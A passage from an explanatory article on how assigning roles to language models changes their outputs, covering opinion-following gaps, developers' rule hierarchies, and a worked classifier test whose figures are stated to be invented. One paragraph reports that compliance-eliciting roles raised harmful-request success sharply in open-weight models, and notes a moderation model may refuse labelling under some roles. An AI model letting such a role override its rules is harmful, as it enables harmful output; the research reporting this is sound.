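| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

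Models followed an opinion less often when it was unusual for the persona's group, by 9.7 points on average, even though the prompt stated the opinion outright. They sometimes wrote the group's stereotypical view instead. For political personas, GPT-3.5 followed the opinion 100% of the time when it was usual for the group and 83.5% of the time when it was unusual, but it showed no such gap for gender.

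A developer can't predict these failures by asking the model for its own opinion. Liu and colleagues asked each model the original survey questions in multiple-choice form. Models chose the side they could argue more reliably only 51.5% of the time, which is about chance. Results from one task may therefore be of little use in predicting a role's effect on another.

### What developers' rules allow

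Companies also set limits on what a role may change. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Platform rules are at the top, and neither developers nor users can override them. Most of the document consists of guidelines, which developers and users can both override. A developer can therefore use a role to change default behaviour, but not to allow something that a platform rule forbids. The October 2025 version added that customization in ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products should never override any principle above the guideline level.

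Anthropic also trains its models on written principles. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, describes how the company uses a "constitution" to give Claude traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. A developer who assigns Claude a role therefore adds to a character that training has already shaped.

A role can get a model to break the rules it is supposed to follow. In the three open-weight models that Lu and colleagues studied, harmful requests succeeded 0.5% to 4.5% of the time on their own and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time with a role designed to elicit compliance. These rules won't affect most classifiers, since choosing between "sports" and "business" doesn't break any. They might affect a moderation classifier, which has to read harmful text. The model may refuse to label some posts in one role but not in another.

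### A test for one classifier

Suppose a developer wants to add "You are a sports reporter, specializing in baseball" to a model that sorts news into four topics. The following test would show what the role does to that classifier:

1. Collect 1,000 recent articles with human labels, 250 per topic. Don't reuse articles that helped to choose the role.
2. Prepare eight prompts: one with no role, five control personas ("helpful assistant" and four paraphrases), the chosen role, and the chosen role with an irrelevant detail, such as "Your favorite color is green".
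3. Run every article five times under each prompt, in a new conversation each time and with the settings the finished system will use. This takes 40,000 requests.
4. Mix the prompts together in random order, so that an outage doesn't affect one more than another. Record refusals, failed requests and unreadable answers separately from wrong labels.

The first thing to calculate is how often two runs give different labels. Two runs with the same prompt show the model's ordinary randomness, and runs with different prompts show randomness plus any effect of the wording. The results might look like this (all the figures in this test are invented):

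| Runs compared | Labels that differ |
|---|---|
| No role and no role | 2.1% |
| No role and a control persona | 3.0% on average, 3.8% at most |
| No role and sports reporter | 7.4% |
| Sports reporter and sports reporter | 2.3% |
| Sports reporter and the version with a favourite colour | 2.6% |

If $D_{ab}$ is the disagreement between prompts $a$ and $b$, and $D_{aa}$ and $D_{bb}$ are their disagreements with themselves, the excess is

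$$E = D_{ab} - \frac{D_{aa} + D_{bb}}{2}.$$

For the sports reporter, the excess is $7.4 - 2.2 = 5.2$ percentage points. For the control personas it is about 1 point, so the role changes labels much more than a neutral rewording does. The favourite colour adds almost nothing. If it had changed as many labels as the role, the developer would have little reason to attribute the changes to the idea of a sports reporter.

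Next, take the most common label from each article's five runs and count the flips between no role and the chosen role, class by class:

| Human label | Corrected | Spoiled | Change in share labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3 | 5 | −0.8 points |
| Sports | 9 | 1 | +3.2 points |
| Business | 4 | 24 | −8.0 points |
| Technology | 6 | 8 | −0.8 points |
| All | 22 | 38 | −1.6 points |

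Overall accuracy falls by 1.6 points, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. Accuracy on business articles falls five times as much, with a p-value below 0.001 even after correction for testing four classes. The developer should also check which labels the 24 newly misclassified articles received. If 19 of them moved to "sports", the role is probably making the model label stories about stadium finance and television rights as sports. Changes from one wrong label to another belong in a separate count.

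The number of articles limits how small an effect the test can detect. If a share $f$ of $n$ articles become right or wrong, the margin of error for the change in accuracy is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{f}{n}}.$$

With 60 such flips in 1,000 articles, this is 1.5 points. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 2,300 articles.

Where people disagree about the right label, the human labels should come from several people of the kind the role describes. If the finished system will label many items in one conversation, the developer should repeat the test after 50 or 100 items, and again after filler of the same length, as Ding and colleagues did.

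It helps to decide in advance what counts as failure, for example a loss of more than 3 points in any class. The test also needs repeating when the provider updates the model, since an update can change which roles harm performance, as it did with GPT-3.5 in 2023.
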